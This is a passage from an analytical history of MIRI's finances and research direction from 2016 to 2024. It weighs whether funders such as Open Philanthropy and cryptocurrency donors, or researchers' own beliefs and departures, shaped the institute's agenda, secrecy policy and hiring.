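Money could still ease that limit after a delay. In 2018 MIRI spent much of its unexpected income on recruitment. It ran eight free workshops for programmers. By November these had led to one full-time hire, and about ten other people had a good chance of joining. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, and could now match what the engineers among them might earn elsewhere. Many of those who joined in 2019 probably came through these programmes, since MIRI said it usually found its recruits at the workshops.

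MIRI's spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, while its research team grew by about 70%. It spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a new office in 2018, and it raised the salaries of staff who had been paid well below market rates. It also had to pay for scarce skills. Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, earned $428,513 in 2019, more than three times as much as Soares, the executive director.

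Money did less to relieve the shortage of agent foundations researchers. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) explained that it had once needed researchers whose taste in problems was extremely close to its own. Its new projects made it clearer what to do next, so it could relax this requirement and hire good engineers. A fast-growing budget would therefore go mostly to engineering, and could change the balance of the research, even if every donor had wanted to pay for mathematics.

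By the end of 2019 reserves were down to 1.4 years of spending, and MIRI planned to hire about ten more people by the end of 2021. Money might have limited its research again if Open Philanthropy hadn't made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020. Later that year MIRI lost confidence in the projects it had been hiring for. In 2021 its revenue was by far its highest ever, but it cut spending by 12%, then by another 22% in 2022. It still had a staff; Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives 32 employees of all kinds for 2022, compared with 26 on the tax form for 2018. But MIRI no longer had a programme that its leaders wanted to expand, so neither money nor a lack of candidates explains how much research it did by then.

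### The machine-learning agenda

If funders steered MIRI's choice of problems, its research should have moved towards their preferences after they gave money or while MIRI was hoping for it. The agenda of May 2016 looks at first like an example. Open Philanthropy's advisers favoured work close to machine learning, and MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of the next year or more on such work. One of the agenda's eight problems concerned a program that learns to recognise tanks from pictures in which every tank appears under cloud and every picture without a tank is sunny. If the program is then shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training doesn't settle the answer and refer the question to a person.

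MIRI announced this agenda four months before the grant, so the money can't have prompted it, but the prospect of money might have. MIRI had been talking to Open Philanthropy for years. In the announcement, MIRI credited Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky with many of the initial ideas and thanked Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussions. Apart from Yudkowsky, these were the same four people who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research that year.

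This is the best evidence that people close to a funder influenced MIRI's choice of problems, but it shows an exchange of ideas more clearly than pressure. Few people worked on the safety of machine learning in 2016, and anyone starting a research agenda on it would have wanted to talk to these four. Christiano had also begun working with MIRI before Open Philanthropy took an interest in it.

MIRI gave several other reasons for the change. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) said it hoped the agenda would draw more machine-learning researchers into the field. In a public question-and-answer session that October (MIRI, 2016), Soares said the agenda followed naturally from hiring researchers with their own views and wasn't a change of strategy. Jessica Taylor argued that the agenda's problems were neglected and that concrete learning systems were easier to think about. None of these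 explanations mentioned funders, but a charity that had chosen its research to please a funder would be unlikely to say so.

MIRI's next decision is more telling, because it did not protect the new agenda until Open Philanthropy's next review. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI had any special advantage in machine learning, but said it might judge the new agenda more favourably than the old one. An institute choosing problems to please this funder would have kept the agenda at least until that review.

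Instead MIRI let it lapse in 2017, when the researchers working on it left or went on leave. MIRI said the problems were important but seemed harder to make progress on than its other work. By the end of the year it could have afforded to replace the researchers, but it chose to hire for other projects. Open Philanthropy then more than doubled its annual support because of logical induction, a result from the agenda that Open Philanthropy's own advisers had criticised. MIRI's hiring plans did not closely follow the funder's preference this time either, since most of the planned hires were for engineering.

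### The new projects and the secrecy

The order of events suggests that the money did not start MIRI's engineering projects, although they began in 2017, the year its income more than doubled. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), written that spring, already described new exploratory research and said MIRI was hiring software engineers. MIRI planned to spend about $2.25 million that year. The first of the large cryptocurrency gifts arrived on 30 May, and most of the year's money came between October and December.

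According to the update, MIRI's senior staff now expected AGI sooner. They pointed to growing investment in AI and to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go without any major new idea. If AGI was close, it was more likely to resemble existing machine-learning systems, and slow research was less likely to finish in time. This gave MIRI a reason to run experiments. It was also a reason to keep the machine-learning agenda, which MIRI dropped partly because staff left.

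The secrecy also began before the money came. MIRI planned to keep the exploratory work private at least until late 2017, to avoid speeding up progress towards AGI and to spare researchers from having to weigh the dangers of each new result. Soares had also concluded the previous October that MIRI was spending too much time writing up its work. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained why research would now be private by default.

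Money might have influenced one decision. MIRI had planned to reconsider in autumn 2017 whether to make some of these projects public. By the end of that year it had enough money to cover 3.6 years of spending, and it no longer needed to show small donors or reviewers what it was doing. Nothing MIRI published shows that this affected its decision to keep the projects private, but an institute with less money would have found it much harder to do so.

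### The case that independent donors removed a check

A much broader version of the argument about 2017 is that donors who didn't ask for evidence allowed MIRI to disregard outside judgment. If so, MIRI would have become less open to assessment as it grew richer and continued projects that a demanding funder would have questioned.

One of MIRI's goals in 2015 was to get public feedback on its agenda from independent researchers. Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave it plenty of feedback in 2016, most of it critical. In March 2017 MIRI said it was optimistic about making a better case to Open Philanthropy, which suggests it thought the problem was largely how it had explained its work. By late 2018 it was keeping so much of its work private that a similar review would have needed MIRI's permission.

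It also gave up a check of its own. For several years MIRI had published forecasts of its progress and then scored the results, on a scale from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". For 2018 Scott Garrabrant had made predictions about the public research in five categories. The results fell short in three of them:

- Decision theory: predicted 3, achieved 2.
- How an agent models a world that contains it: predicted 3, achieved 1.
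- How an agent can safely delegate to another: predicted 2, achieved 1.

MIRI warned that these scores didn't measure its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would publish. This was consistent with the policy, but it left donors with even less information.

MIRI could have afforded to lose Open Philanthropy, its most demanding funder, in 2017 and 2018. Other donors gave about $4.6 million in 2017, more than twice what MIRI spent that year, and roughly enough to cover the whole budget in 2018.

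One benefit of this freedom was that MIRI could pay for a larger internship programme in 2018. Evan Hubinger, an intern that year, was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which explains how a trained system might acquire goals different from those its designers trained it to have. MIRI considered the paper as important an account of the alignment problem as its own main introduction to agent foundations, and was delighted by the research it prompted elsewhere. Hubinger joined the staff in 2019. He might have written the paper without the extra money, but charities cut programmes like this first when they are short of money.

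The weakness of the argument is that donors who had made their money in cryptocurrency were not the only ones who did not act as a check on MIRI. Donors who did ask questions behaved in much the same way. In 2019 other donors covered less than half of MIRI's spending, and Open Philanthropy was again in a position to make demands. MIRI had said in its review of 2018 that its new projects were going significantly slower than it would like. In December 2019 Soares said progress had again been slower than expected, and he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusion. Two months later Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, as general support.

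### The case for beliefs and departures

The rival explanation is that the researchers worked on what they believed in, and the programme changed when they changed their minds or left. If so, new directions should have followed arrivals, departures and changes of view, however much money MIRI had.

Changes in staff and beliefs fit the dates better than changes in funding. The three people who took up the machine-learning agenda had all joined in 2015, and work on it declined when they moved on. The new projects followed a change of view about when AGI would arrive. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on large research programmes in 2020, when MIRI's revenue was higher than in any earlier year. MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, and both times it had enough money to cover more than two years of spending. No funder is known to have asked for any of these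 decisions.

Individual researchers had the same freedom. MIRI said that its more mathematical work in particular depended on each person's own view of the problem, and that it didn't expect everyone to agree. Around December 2018, Abram Demski moved from the traditional approach to decision theory towards learning theory, much as Vanessa Kosoy had done. He attributed the move to a change in his own thinking, and it had no obvious connection to any grant.

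The explanation relies heavily on what MIRI said about its own motives. It also can't be completely separated from money, because someone had to pay the people whose beliefs mattered. Donors to the 2015 fundraiser helped MIRI employ Taylor and Garrabrant, who went on to lead very different lines of work, but the donors could not choose between the two.

Beliefs and departures therefore explain the direction of the research better than funding does. Independent money may still explain how MIRI could continue in that direction for so long, but a stricter funder would have had to act early to make much difference. MIRI had net assets of $8.6 million at the end of 2019 and spent $7.7 million in 2020. Even if no one had donated that year, it could have paid for nearly all of its research until the month its leaders announced that the new projects had largely failed.
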